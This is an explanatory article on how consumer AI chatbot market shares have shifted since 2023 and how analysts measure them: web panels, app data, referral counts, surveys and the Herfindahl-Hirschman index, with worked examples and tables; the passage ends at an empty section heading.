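# Market shares of consumer AI chatbots since 2023: how they have shifted, why, and how they are measured

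## The products, the companies and the meaning of market share

A consumer chatbot is a general-purpose AI assistant that people use directly through a website or an app. The user types or speaks a request in ordinary language, and a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text) produces the answer. The companies behind these chatbots also sell their models to software developers and other firms, but figures for consumer use exclude that business.

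The market dates from 30 November 2022, when the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of its present rivals appeared within the following year. The main products, in order of launch, are these:

| Chatbot | Owner | Launch | Search engine, phone system, browser or social network under the same owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | November 2022 | None now; a browser, Atlas, from October 2025 to August 2026 |
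| Perplexity | Perplexity AI | December 2022 | Perplexity is itself an AI search engine; Comet browser |
| Copilot | Microsoft | February 2023, as part of Bing | Bing search, Edge browser, LinkedIn; also Windows, on computers |
| Claude | Anthropic | March 2023 | None |
| Gemini | Google | March 2023, as Bard | Google Search, Android phones, Chrome browser, YouTube |
| Meta AI | Meta | September 2023 | Facebook, Instagram; also the messaging app WhatsApp |
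| Grok | SpaceX, through its AI subsidiary (formerly xAI) | November 2023 | X, formerly Twitter |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek, a Chinese company | January 2025 (phone app) | None |

The last column matters because Google, Microsoft and Meta already reached enormous audiences through other products before they offered a chatbot, while OpenAI and Anthropic had no existing audience. OpenAI tried to create its own channel to users with Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, which it presented in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). It gave up on the separate product within a year. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026 and that its functions were moving into ChatGPT.

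Several of these chatbots are also embedded assistants, which people can use inside another product. Copilot is available in Windows, Meta AI in WhatsApp, Grok in X, and Gemini in various Google services. This complicates any count of their use, because a question put to Meta AI in WhatsApp, for example, adds nothing to the traffic of Meta AI's own website.

### What a share can be a share of

In most industries, market share means share of sales. That works badly for chatbots because most people who use them pay nothing. Analysts therefore measure use, which they can count in people, visits, sessions or time, though they can also compare revenue.

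Companies usually measure a product's audience in active users. Daily, weekly and monthly active users are the people who use the product at least once in a given day, week or month. Each company decides what counts as use. Longer periods give larger numbers because they include more occasional users. OpenAI usually publishes weekly figures for ChatGPT and Google monthly ones for the Gemini app, so the two are not directly comparable. For websites, the nearest equivalent is the unique visitor, a person or device counted once per site per month, however often it returns.

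User counts also can't simply be added together, because the same person may be counted more than once. *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* is an analysis by the chief executive of Graphite, a marketing agency, who discloses a financial interest in AI and search looking large. It reports estimates for ChatGPT in September 2025 from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb. These were 133 million weekly users on Android, 310 million weekly users on iOS and 459 million monthly visitors on the web, for a total of 902 million. Graphite regards this total as roughly consistent with OpenAI's October announcement of more than 800 million weekly users. That is a reasonable check on the data, but 902 million is not a number of people. Anyone who used ChatGPT on both a phone and a computer is counted twice, and the total mixes a monthly figure with two weekly ones. Adding up different companies' users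 also double counts anyone who uses two chatbots.

Partly for this reason, Graphite prefers to count occasions of use. On the web the unit is the visit, a stretch of activity on a site that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity or at midnight. Someone who asks a question at 9:00, another at 9:20 and a third at 10:30 has made two visits. In a phone app the unit is the session, a period in which the app is open and in use, and the documentation Graphite cites gives no fixed 30-minute rule for it. Three quick looks at an app within ten minutes might therefore count as three sessions, but as one visit on a website. Graphite adds visits and sessions together even though they are different units. This is probably better than ignoring apps, which it estimates account for 83% of chatbot use worldwide and 75% in the United States.

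Neither unit measures how much a person did. A visit may involve a single question or an afternoon of work. Time spent, the total minutes people have a chatbot open, captures some of that difference, but slow answers also add to it. Revenue, the money a chatbot earns from subscriptions and advertising, measures what that use is worth to the seller, so it gives almost no weight to people on a free tier (the unpaid version, usually with limits or advertising).

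An invented example shows how much market share can depend on the unit used to measure it. Suppose 100 people in a small country use chatbots during one month and have three to choose from. Chatbot A is the most famous, B comes installed on phones, and C appeals to a few heavy users. Subscriptions cost $20, and none of the companies sells advertising.

| Unit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who used it at least once | 80 | 60 | 10 |
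| Visits | 1,200 (60%) | 600 (30%) | 200 (10%) |
| Minutes | 3,600 (45%) | 1,200 (15%) | 3,200 (40%) |
| Revenue | $80 (40%) | $20 (10%) | $100 (50%) |

A has 60% of visits and C has 50% of revenue, so each could truthfully claim to be the market leader. The row for people can also be read in two ways. A reaches 80% of chatbot users, but the three user counts add up to 150 because many people use more than one chatbot, and A's part of that total is only 53%. Real reports use "share" for both kinds of percentage.

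A chatbot's market share also depends on the comparison set, the list of chatbots whose combined use counts as 100%. If an analyst adds a fourth product to the invented market, say an assistant that gets 1,000 visits inside a messaging app, A's share of visits drops from 60% to 40% even though no user has changed habits.

### How concentration is measured

Shares describe each firm separately. To describe the whole market with one number, economists and competition authorities commonly use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

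HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For visits in the invented market, this gives 60² + 30² + 10² = 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600. A single seller would score 100² = 10,000, and a market of very many small firms would score close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so A contributes four times as many points as B with only twice the share.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), the federal agencies that review mergers generally consider a market moderately concentrated if it scores between 1,000 and 1,800 points on the index, and highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. In a highly concentrated market, the agencies presume that a merger that adds more than 100 points is likely to increase market power. If B and C merged, the index would rise by 2 × 30 × 10 = 600 points, to 5,200, and the two companies would have to overcome that presumption.

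These levels come from the 2023 merger guidelines, which the Biden administration issued and which remained in use after it left office. As chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Ferguson (2025) told staff in a memorandum, *Merger Guidelines*, that the 2023 text would remain the framework for merger review until the agencies adopted revisions. In July 2026 the US chapter of Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) still described the guidelines as shaping review and enforcement.

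A market can easily exceed the 1,800 threshold. Five firms of equal size score 2,000, so it takes at least six firms to stay below it. A single firm with 43% of the market contributes 1,849 points by itself. Any chatbot market in which one product has close to half of the use is therefore highly concentrated by this standard, and classifying it that way adds little to knowing the leader's share.

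The index also doesn't identify the leader. In the invented market, its scores are similar, at 4,600 by visits and 4,200 by revenue, but A leads by visits and C by revenue. Every weakness in the underlying shares also affects the index. For example, including the messaging assistant in the comparison set lowers the score for visits from 4,600 to about 3,160.

### Why a high share is not yet market power

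Market power is a firm's ability to raise its price or worsen its product without losing so many customers that the change is unprofitable. Price is hardly a usable test for a free chatbot, so the evidence would have to be other changes that users put up with, such as more advertising, tighter limits on free use, or looser treatment of personal data. A high market share is a reason to look for market power but does not establish it, for two main reasons.

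A chatbot's market share depends on which products are counted as competitors. Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had about 89% of worldwide sessions in October to December 2025, counting web visits and app sessions for five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok and Claude). It also calculated a share of search by counting only the chatbot use in which people ask for information or advice, roughly half, and adding visits to six search engines. By that measure, ChatGPT's worldwide share in the same quarter was about 20%, and Graphite treats its adjustment for information-seeking as an upper bound. The broader market seems right for people who want a fact, because they can easily use a search engine instead, but a page of links is little help to someone who wants a letter rewritten. A company could therefore face strong competition for the first kind of request and weak competition for the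 second.

The FTC sued Meta (then called Facebook), alleging that it had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to maintain a monopoly. As Chambers recounts, Judge James Boasberg ruled on 18 November 2025 that the agency had failed to prove that Meta holds a monopoly, and the FTC appealed in January 2026. The dispute was largely about whether TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market as Facebook and Instagram, and Boasberg decided that they did.

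The other reason is that market power depends on what would happen if the firm treated its users worse, and a share describes only the present. A company may hold most of a market because its product is the best available, and lose it quickly when a better one appears. *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), a policy brief from the intergovernmental OECD, argues that whether AI markets remain contestable matters more than whether they are concentrated at one moment. A contestable market is, roughly, one where users can switch easily and no gatekeeper or exclusionary conduct keeps rivals out.

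The brief's evidence on AI models is fairly encouraging. The number of developers of language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period. Three years ago, two developers offered the best model available at some price. Eight do now, and a developer typically stays in that group for only a few months.

However, this evidence is about models, and the prices are for customers who pay by the amount of text processed. It may be of little use for understanding consumers, since a person using a free chatbot on a phone may not notice a cheaper and better model that a software firm paying those prices has good reason to notice. For consumer and business applications, the OECD brief lists different risks: lock-in, exclusive distribution, default positions and the bundling of AI with existing products. It also acknowledges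 that data on market shares are difficult to obtain.

A small share can also be misleading, because the chatbot may belong to a company that has a great deal of power in a neighboring market and can use it to promote the chatbot. The table of owners is a better guide to that possibility than any count of visits.

### What can move a share

A product's share can fall while its use grows. If product A's visits rose from 1,200 to 1,500 while the total rose from 2,000 to 3,000, its share would drop from 60% to 50%, even though it might not have lost any users. Economists distinguish diversion, or growth taken from rivals, from market expansion, or growth from new users or new uses. Search is an example of market expansion. Graphite estimates that visits to search engines have stayed flat since ChatGPT appeared, but that searching as a whole, including information-seeking with chatbots, grew by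 26% worldwide between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. Search engines may still have lost some visits to chatbots, since their visits might otherwise have grown.

Distribution is the most obvious force that could shift users between chatbots. It works partly through the default assistant, which a device or program opens unless the user chooses another. Using the default takes no effort, so control of a phone's operating system or a browser might be worth more than a somewhat better model.

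How long a chatbot's advantage lasts depends on whether its users also use rivals and how easily they can switch. Multihoming means using more than one chatbot over the same period, which is easy when the products are free. A switching cost is whatever a user loses or must redo when moving to another chatbot, such as saved conversations or personal details the chatbot has stored. Where multihoming is common and switching costs are low, a rival can win some use by being better at just one task. High switching costs make it harder for later products to draw users away from earlier ones.

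Model quality, brand, trust, subscription prices and the generosity of free plans may also influence which chatbot people use. The effects of all these factors are hard to separate because a company can release a better model, put it on millions of phones and give away its paid plan within the same few weeks.

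## How analysts estimate chatbot use

Only the company that runs a chatbot can count every use of it. Outside analysts estimate use from browsing on a sample of devices, activity in phone apps, clicks from chatbots to other websites, company announcements, and surveys. Each of these sources misses some use, and a change in how analysts collect the data can look like a change in the market.

### Web panels

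A panel is a sample of people or devices whose activity a firm records and then scales up to estimate total use. In the simplest case, if one in 1,000 internet users in a country belonged to the panel, and together they made 2,000 visits to a site in a month, the estimate would be 2 million visits. Real panels need much more adjustment because their members are not typical of other internet users.

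Similarweb combines four kinds of data. Its consumer products record browsing on their users' devices. Partners such as internet providers and other measurement companies supply more behavioral data, and automated programs collect public information from websites and apps. Many site and app owners also share their own visitor records. Bohm, writing for Similarweb, said more than 100,000 had connected theirs directly.

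For sites whose owners share their records, Similarweb has both its own raw signals and the real number of visits. It models how the two are related, then uses that relationship to scale the signals from other sites. The accuracy of a chatbot's estimate therefore depends on how closely its users resemble those of the sites that share records. If a chatbot's users were unusually likely to block tracking, for instance, its estimate would probably be too low.

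Comscore, an older American measurement firm, uses a similar method, combining a recruited panel with counts from tags that publishers put on their own pages.

Similarweb expects its trends to agree with site owners' data, but it does not expect the levels to match exactly. It points out that even the tools owners use can differ by up to 30% for the same site. It also considers its estimates better for bigger sites. The major chatbots are all very big sites, but the figures for a minor chatbot in a small country rest on much less data.

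A site's estimated traffic can also move because the model has changed, even if people's habits haven't. When Similarweb added more site owners' records from the UK and Japan, Bohm warned customers that estimates of desktop visits there might rise. In another update, Similarweb improved its filtering of automated traffic and recalibrated its estimates to a new version of Google's analytics software.

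*Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), by the marketing agency Momentic, calculates market share by dividing Similarweb's estimate of monthly visits to each chatbot's website by the total for seven chatbots. It includes only chatbots with their own web address and at least roughly 50 million visits a month, which excludes Meta AI. By this method, ChatGPT had 56.6% of worldwide visits to the seven sites in October 2026, down from 57.4% in September.

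An error of the same percentage in all seven chatbots' estimates would cancel out when calculating shares, but an error in only one would distort them. If ChatGPT's true visits were 10% higher or lower than estimated and the other six figures were right, its share would be anywhere from 54% to 59%. Estimates of changes over time are more reliable, because an error that stays constant from month to month mostly cancels out. Still, if ChatGPT's error shifted by about 3% relative to the others, that would be enough to produce October's 0.8-point decline.

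The press often reports such data more precisely than their accuracy justifies. Fortune (2026) reported Similarweb estimates that Gemini's web traffic rose 28.38% in December 2025 and ChatGPT's fell 5.59%. Gemini's rise is large enough to take seriously, but the estimates are not accurate to two decimal places.

### Copilot's change of address

Web panels count visits to addresses, so an analyst has to know which addresses belong to which chatbot. In September 2026 Microsoft began moving Copilot's consumer website from an address under its main corporate domain to a separate Copilot domain. Momentic tracked both:

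| Worldwide web visits to Copilot, 2026 (millions) | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old address | 73.5 | 64.4 | 31.0 |
| New address | 1.8 | 16.5 | 49.1 |
| Both | 75.3 | 80.9 | 80.1 |

Visits to Copilot's old address fell 52% in October, but total visits to its old and new addresses were almost flat. Momentic had missed the new address a month earlier and had to raise Copilot's September share from 0.6% to 0.8% of worldwide web visits to the seven chatbots.

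The corrected total may be somewhat too high. By October, the old address mostly forwarded people to the new one. 69% of its visits that month ended without going further into the site, compared with 34% at the new address. If Similarweb recorded some of those people at both addresses, the total counts them twice, and the true October figure could be anywhere between 49.1 million and 80.1 million. "Flat" is therefore a reasonable but uncertain reading.

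Bard's website became Gemini's in February 2024, and ChatGPT moved to its present address in May 2024. In both cases, Graphite combined traffic from the old and new addresses. Until January 2025, Grok's web version was a page inside X, for which Graphite had no separate traffic data.

People can also land on a chatbot's website without choosing to visit it. Copilot's US web visits roughly doubled in spring 2026, from 21.5 million in February to between 40 and 48 million a month from March to June. About two thirds of those spring visits ended immediately. Momentic thinks this fits people arriving from another Microsoft product better than people choosing Copilot's website.

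### App estimates

Web panels don't count phone app use, so they underestimate the use of some chatbots far more than others. According to Momentic's breakdown of Similarweb data for the United States in May 2026, apps accounted for 15% of Copilot's combined web and app users, 29% of Claude's, 38% of ChatGPT's and 60% of Perplexity's. These percentages are rough because a person who used both the app and the website counts twice.

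Firms that specialize in apps generally estimate the number of users by combining samples of phones, records from developers who agree to share them, and public signals such as app-store rankings. Their models are commercial secrets, so outsiders can judge them mainly by their results.

Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) uses a measure that the firm calls True Audience, meaning unique users across a chatbot's mobile app and website. This is a real improvement on adding the two together, as Graphite did to reach its 902 million for ChatGPT. The formula is simple:

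unique users = app users + web users − people who use both

The last term, the overlap, is the hardest to estimate. Suppose a chatbot has 60 million app users and 50 million web users. If 30 million people use both, its audience is 80 million, but if only 10 million do, it is 100 million. To measure the overlap, a firm must recognize that a phone and a computer belong to the same person, which it can observe directly for only some people. Sensor Tower doesn't explain in its announcement of the report how it matches devices. Matching errors would matter most for chatbots that many people use on both kinds of device. The measure also removes duplicates only within each chatbot, so someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts in both audiences.

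Apptopia, another app-data firm, publishes shares of daily active users based on app use alone. *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026), by the firm's public relations director, presents the figures without describing how Apptopia produces them. Averaged over a month, a daily count gives a person who opens an app every day 30 times the weight of one who opens it once, whereas a monthly count weights them equally. Apptopia's shares therefore favor chatbots that people use routinely on their phones, and they leave out someone who works with Claude in a browser all day. Blacker also reports that about 20% of AI users use at least two apps, so these shares, too, count some people more than once.

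### How well the estimates stand up

Graphite checked Similarweb's estimates against the owners' records for eight websites. For each site, it compared Similarweb's estimate of monthly visits from search engines with the owner's monthly count of clicks in Google's tools, from September 2024 to November 2025. It calculated the correlation between the two separately for US and worldwide traffic. Correlation is 1 when two series rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 when they are unrelated. The 16 correlations ranged from 0.46 to 1.00, with a median of 0.86. One site scored 0.90 in the US but 0.47 worldwide.

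This supports Similarweb's claim about trends, at least for most of the eight sites. It is weak evidence that the levels are accurate, because a tool that reported half of the true clicks every month would still score a perfect 1. The sites were also ordinary websites that people reached through search engines, but people probably reach chatbots in other ways.

Graphite provides one check on the size of Similarweb's traffic estimates. Google announced in March 2025 that it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. Similarweb estimated that Google received 852.3 billion visits in 2024, averaging 6.7 pages each, or about 5.7 trillion page views. The estimate is clearly of the right order of magnitude, although a page view is not always a new search and Google's figure is only a minimum.

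Graphite had no data to check Similarweb's app estimates. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports Graphite's latest estimate for ChatGPT as 61.35 billion web and app sessions in September 2026. Momentic's figures, also from Similarweb, imply about 5.9 billion web visits to ChatGPT that month. Roughly nine tenths of Graphite's ChatGPT total must therefore come from app estimates it could not check, which is a serious gap. Graphite also no longer considers its comparison of chatbots with search engines reliable, according to Southern's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (2026).

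The OECD's AI team checked Similarweb's data differently, by comparing it with two other sources. In *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (2026), the team estimated each country's rate of chatbot use by taking Similarweb's counts of unique visitors to the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, removing the overlap between the three, and dividing by population. Across countries, these rates had a correlation of 0.63 with survey figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, and 0.78 with estimates by Microsoft.

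Similarweb's data accounted for about 40% of the variation between countries in Eurostat's survey and about 61% of the variation in Microsoft's estimates (the squares of the two correlations). The agreement with Eurostat may be weaker partly because European countries resemble one another more than countries worldwide do, and correlations tend to be lower when the range is narrow. Similarweb and Microsoft may also share some errors, because both observe devices, while Eurostat surveys people.

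Microsoft's estimates also depend on assumptions, so they are not a fixed standard. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), Microsoft starts with usage data from its own products and adjusts them for device and operating system market shares, internet access and population. If its assumptions about devices in a country are wrong, its estimate for that country will be wrong too.

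The three sources gave fairly close estimates, even though they cover different countries and age groups and define users differently. The OECD team's average was 27% of the population in the last quarter of 2025, against 30% in Microsoft's data and just under 33% in Eurostat's. Eurostat counts anyone who used generative AI in the past three months and Microsoft uses a six-month window, while the OECD team averages monthly visitors. The OECD measure also excludes app use and the AI summaries in Google's search results, which Eurostat's respondents may count.

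Neither Graphite nor the OECD team tested market shares. Similarweb could correctly estimate how many people in Japan use chatbots but misjudge how they divide their visits between ChatGPT and Gemini. The direct test would compare Similarweb's estimates with OpenAI's and Google's own counts of web visits, but those companies announce numbers of users instead.

### Referral counts

More than a million websites use tracking code from Statcounter, an Irish-owned web analytics company, to study their visitors. When Statcounter launched its chatbot figures, it said that they measured how many referrals each chatbot sends to websites, Sync NI reported. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) describes them the same way. The company does not estimate visits to the chatbots themselves. The press doesn't always make this distinction. TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time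 low'*, for example, reported a fall in referral share as a fall in use.

Statcounter's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains how the company counts referrals from search engines, and it treats links in Bing's chatbot the same way. When a person clicks a link in the chatbot's answer, the browser loads the page and usually passes along the name of the site where the link was. If the page carries Statcounter's code, the click counts as one referral. A person who opens three such pages therefore adds three referrals, and anyone who reads the answer without clicking is not counted.

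Chatbots that people use to look things up therefore score much higher than those they use for writing or programming. This probably explains why Perplexity ranks far higher in Statcounter's data than in web visits, and why Claude ranks far lower. Grok is missing from the data because it does not pass along the information that identifies its referrals.

The mix of websites sampled also affects estimates. *Which AI chatbot does each industry depend on?* (locaihost_data, 2026) used Similarweb data on 2,429 large sites and found that ChatGPT supplied 83.5% of chatbot referrals at the typical university site but 39.6% at news sites. A sample with more universities would give ChatGPT a larger share.

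Statcounter doesn't weight its data to correct for the mix of countries. It argues that weighting would add errors, and that users of the data can apply their own weights. Its published sample sizes, from July 2022, include 432 million page views in Turkey and 224 million in the UK, although the two countries' populations are much closer in size. Large samples reduce random error, but they don't make the data representative.

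A chatbot company can also change how many referrals it sends by redesigning its answers. SEO-DAY's *ChatGPT dominates AI referral traffic* describes a set of websites where referrals from ChatGPT fell from 448,412 to 213,345 in November 2025 and recovered to 442,609 in December. It attributes the drop to a product decision by OpenAI. But ChatGPT's worldwide share of referrals from the six chatbots Statcounter tracks barely changed in November, rising from 81.35% to 81.84%. The two samples evidently captured different things, because ChatGPT's share would have dropped below 70% if its referrals had also halved on Statcounter's sites while those from the other chatbots held steady.

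Referral data can still reflect real changes in use. Claude's share of worldwide referrals rose from 1.37% in February 2026 to 2.91% in March, and Similarweb's estimate of Claude's web visits also slightly more than doubled.

### Statcounter's October 2026 jump

In September 2026 Statcounter attributed 80.48% of worldwide chatbot referrals to ChatGPT and 10.91% to Gemini, figures that SeoProfy also cites. Statcounter's October figures, according to Momentic, were 51.58% for ChatGPT and 28.86% for Gemini. A 29-point fall in ChatGPT's share in one month would be extraordinary if it reflected how people use chatbots, and Similarweb's estimate of ChatGPT's web visits rose by 2% that month.

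A fall in ChatGPT's referrals is a more likely explanation for the change in shares than a rise in its rivals'. If ChatGPT's referrals had stayed constant, its rivals' combined referrals would have had to grow almost fourfold in a month, Gemini's by a factor of about 4.1 and the others' by about 3.5. It is hard to see why referrals from several unrelated companies' chatbots would grow that much at once. If the rivals' referrals had stayed constant instead, ChatGPT's would have fallen by about three quarters. That requires only one change, and it also explains why Gemini's portion of the non-ChatGPT referrals hardly moved, from 56% to 60%.

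So Statcounter's count of ChatGPT referrals most likely collapsed. The arithmetic doesn't show why. ChatGPT may have begun to show fewer links, or stopped identifying itself as the source when people click them. Statcounter may have changed its detection or removed traffic that it judged to be automated.

Statcounter does not appear to have published an explanation. It reserves the right to correct its data for 45 days after publication, so the October figure may change until mid-December 2026. It also says it notes significant revisions on its graphs.

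Changes in how Statcounter counts have caused sudden shifts in its figures before. In August 2011, Twitter's share of social media referrals jumped in many regions after Statcounter began to recognize the site's shortened links. In April 2012, the phone operating system Symbian appeared to lose much of its use because Statcounter had corrected its classification of Nokia phones.

The chatbot series had its own oddities before October. DeepSeek's share of worldwide referrals fell from 2.7% in August 2025 to 0.18% in September and 0.01% in October, yet its web visits stayed between 3.2% and 4.3% of the worldwide total for Momentic's seven chatbots from August onward. Copilot's referral share rose from 0.23% in April 2025 to 5.18% in May. It is best not to use the October figure as evidence about ChatGPT's popularity until someone explains it.

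### Company announcements

A company has complete records of how its own product is used, including app use that outsiders can only estimate. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users on 29 September 2026, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported 950 million monthly users of the Gemini app on 22 July. These figures are probably the best evidence of scale, but analysts can't calculate market shares from them. One is a weekly count and the other is monthly, and Momentic found no comparable current figures for Claude, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity or Copilot's website.

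Companies also tend to announce user numbers when they are impressive, and may announce nothing during a decline. The figures are most useful for following one product over time, as long as the company doesn't change what it counts. Fortune reported that Alphabet counted more than 750 million monthly Gemini users in early February 2026, an increase of roughly 200 million in less than six months. The announcements don't show how many of the new users had previously used ChatGPT, or still did.

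### Surveys

Of these methods, only surveys let analysts ask people why they chose a chatbot, which one they rely on most and whether they have switched. A single survey question can also cover use on phones, on computers and through embedded assistants. But the answers depend on people's memory and on how they interpret the question. For example, someone who reads an AI summary above Google's search results may or may not count that as using Gemini.

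Zou's June 2026 survey is the main source of this kind for American users. Zou recruited 1,999 US users of AI through Prolific, an online platform that pays study participants, and weighted the answers to represent the AI-using population. Weighting gives more influence to groups that are underrepresented in the sample. For example, if women made up 40% of respondents but 50% of AI users, each woman's answer would count 1.25 times and each man's about 0.83 times.

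A random sample of 1,999 people would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way. Prolific's members are volunteers, so that margin covers only part of the uncertainty. People who do paid tasks online may be more comfortable with new software than other AI users of the same age and sex, and weighting can't correct for differences the researcher hasn't measured. The weights also require reliable information about who uses AI, which has to come from another survey or estimate. Because the sample includes only AI users, it can't show how many Americans use chatbots. It is better suited to comparing how and why different groups use them, and a large gap between groups is more reliable than an exact percentage.

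### The measurers' interests

Most organizations that publish these figures have something to sell. Similarweb, Sensor Tower and Apptopia sell data, and Statcounter sells analytics to website owners. Graphite, Momentic and SeoProfy sell marketing services. Zou's employer, Profound, sells companies tools for tracking how their brands appear in chatbots' answers.

These businesses all benefit when the market looks large and changes quickly, because clients then need new data and advice every month. Statcounter's chief executive, for instance, concluded from the April 2026 figures that website owners should no longer optimize for a single chatbot. This interest is more likely to influence which numbers a firm puts in its headline than to distort the numbers themselves. None of these businesses has an obvious reason to prefer ChatGPT to Gemini. Microsoft, by contrast, sells Copilot as well as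 publishing estimates of AI use.

The OECD and Eurostat don't sell chatbots or marketing. But the OECD team's estimates rely entirely on Similarweb for web traffic data, as do Momentic's market shares. Graphite's estimates rely entirely on Similarweb for both web and app data. When these three sources agree, it is partly because they use the same data.

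## Why figures for the same period disagree

Published figures put ChatGPT's market share in 2026 anywhere from about 40% to more than 80%. The press often leaves out what the percentage is a share of. For example, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI’s free-for-all era may be coming to an end* that ChatGPT had fallen to 46.4% of the AI assistant market, but did not mention that Sensor Tower had counted users rather than visits or time.

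| ChatGPT's share | Unit | Comparison set | Place | Month in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | Daily users of mobile apps | Seven apps | United States | February | Blacker |
| 57% | Daily users of mobile apps | Seven apps | Worldwide | February | Blacker |
| 46.4% | Monthly users of app or website | At least seven chatbots, including Meta AI | Worldwide | May | Nolan |
| 53.7% | Web visits | Seven websites | Worldwide | May | Momentic |
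| 56.6% | Web visits | Seven websites | Worldwide | October | Momentic |
| 62.9% | Web visits | Seven websites | United States | October | Momentic |
| Over 81% | Web visits plus app sessions | Six chatbots | Worldwide | September | EconoTimes |

The different months account for little of the disagreement. In May, Sensor Tower's share of users and Similarweb's share of web visits differed by 7 points, while Similarweb's figure changed by only 3 points between May and October.

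### From visitors to visits

Similarweb estimates how many people visit each chatbot's website and how often they visit, so its data can produce two different market shares for the same month, one based on visitors and the other on total visits. Total visits are the number of visitors multiplied by visits per visitor. The table below uses the worldwide estimates that Momentic published for September 2026.

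| Website | Unique visitors (millions) | Share of summed visitors | Visits per visitor | Visits (millions) | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 492.6 | 47.8% | 12.0 | 5,911 | 57.5% |
| Gemini | 313.1 | 30.4% | 8.4 | 2,630 | 25.6% |
| Claude | 119.0 | 11.6% | 8.5 | 1,012 | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek | 43.1 | 4.2% | 8.3 | 358 | 3.5% |
| Grok | 31.2 | 3.0% | 6.6 | 206 | 2.0% |
| Perplexity | 17.1 | 1.7% | 5.4 | 92 | 0.9% |
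| Copilot (old address only) | 14.0 | 1.4% | 4.6 | 64 | 0.6% |
| Total | 1,030.1 | | 10.0 | 10,273 | |

ChatGPT has 48% of the visitors but 57% of the visits because its visitors return more often than the average of 10 times a month:

share of visits = share of visitors × (visits per visitor ÷ average visits per visitor)

For ChatGPT, this is 47.8% × (12.0 ÷ 10.0), or about 57%.

The total of 1,030 million counts a person once for every site they visited. The number of different people is between 493 million, if every visitor to the other six sites also visited ChatGPT, and 1,030 million, if nobody visited more than one site. ChatGPT therefore reached between 48% and 100% of the people who visited any of the seven sites.

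Salience's *Similarweb 2026 Generative AI Landscape* cites 655 million unique visitors to generative AI platforms between June 2025 and May 2026. If that counts each person once, ChatGPT's 493 million would be about three quarters of them, which is within the range above. This is only a rough indication of how much the 48% understates ChatGPT's reach, because the periods don't match and the 655 million may cover many more sites.

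Surveys avoid the problem by asking each person about every chatbot. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed US AI users in June 2026 and found that 85.7% had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77.4% had used Gemini. The gap was much wider when people named their primary assistant, the one they use most, with 58.2% naming ChatGPT and 25.4% naming Gemini.

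### From visits to sessions

Graphite's figure of over 81% adds app sessions to web visits. Subtracting Similarweb's web visits from Graphite's totals shows where the increase comes from. These are worldwide figures for September 2026, and the rivals are Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek:

| Billions | ChatGPT | Five rivals | ChatGPT's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits | 5.9 | 4.3 | 58% |
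| App sessions | 55.4 | About 10 | About 85% |
| Both | 61.35 | About 14.3 | 81% |

App sessions outnumber web visits by more than six to one, so the combined share is close to the app share.

There are so many app sessions partly because the counting rule for apps is looser. If three app sessions counted as one web visit for every chatbot, ChatGPT would have 24.4 billion visits and its rivals 7.6 billion, giving it a 76% share. Even at ten sessions to one visit, its share would be 68%. The counting rule alone therefore can't explain the gap between 58% and 81%, unless it inflates ChatGPT's sessions much more than its rivals'. ChatGPT seems to have a larger lead on phones than on the web.

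The total for ChatGPT is also plausible. Sensor Tower estimated that the app reached a billion monthly users in May 2026. With that many users, the total would mean about 55 sessions per user in September. The Chinese data firm QuestMobile found that users of the Chinese chatbot Doubao opened it an average of 72 times that month, according to 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026).

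The rivals' totals are more doubtful. EconoTimes notes that no rival had 10% of the sessions, so Gemini had fewer than 7.6 billion. That is at most 8 sessions a month for each of the 950 million monthly users that Alphabet reported in July, compared with about 51 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Gemini's users may well be more casual, but many also reach it through the Google app and other products, and Similarweb's data for the Gemini app and website may miss them.

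Data firms disagree on how many Americans use chatbot apps. Similarweb's estimates for May 2026 add up to 104 million US app users across Momentic's seven chatbots, counting some people more than once. *State of Mobile 2026 report shows AI chatbot search and assistant growth* gives around 110 million who use chatbots only through apps, which leaves out people who also use the websites. It covers ten assistants, but the three extra ones would need a great many users to account for the difference.

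The choice of unit also changes how concentrated the market appears. The worldwide Herfindahl-Hirschman index for September 2026 is about 3,400 for summed web visitors, 4,100 for web visits, and roughly 6,600 to 6,800 for sessions. In the sessions figure, ChatGPT's 81% share contributes about 6,560 points, and the five rivals, each below 10%, can add only about 70 to 180.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. That number is three when shares are measured by visitors, two and a half by visits, and one and a half by sessions. The market is highly concentrated by all three measures, but Gemini looks like a substantial competitor or a minor one depending on which is used.

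### Why two app studies found 45% and 79%

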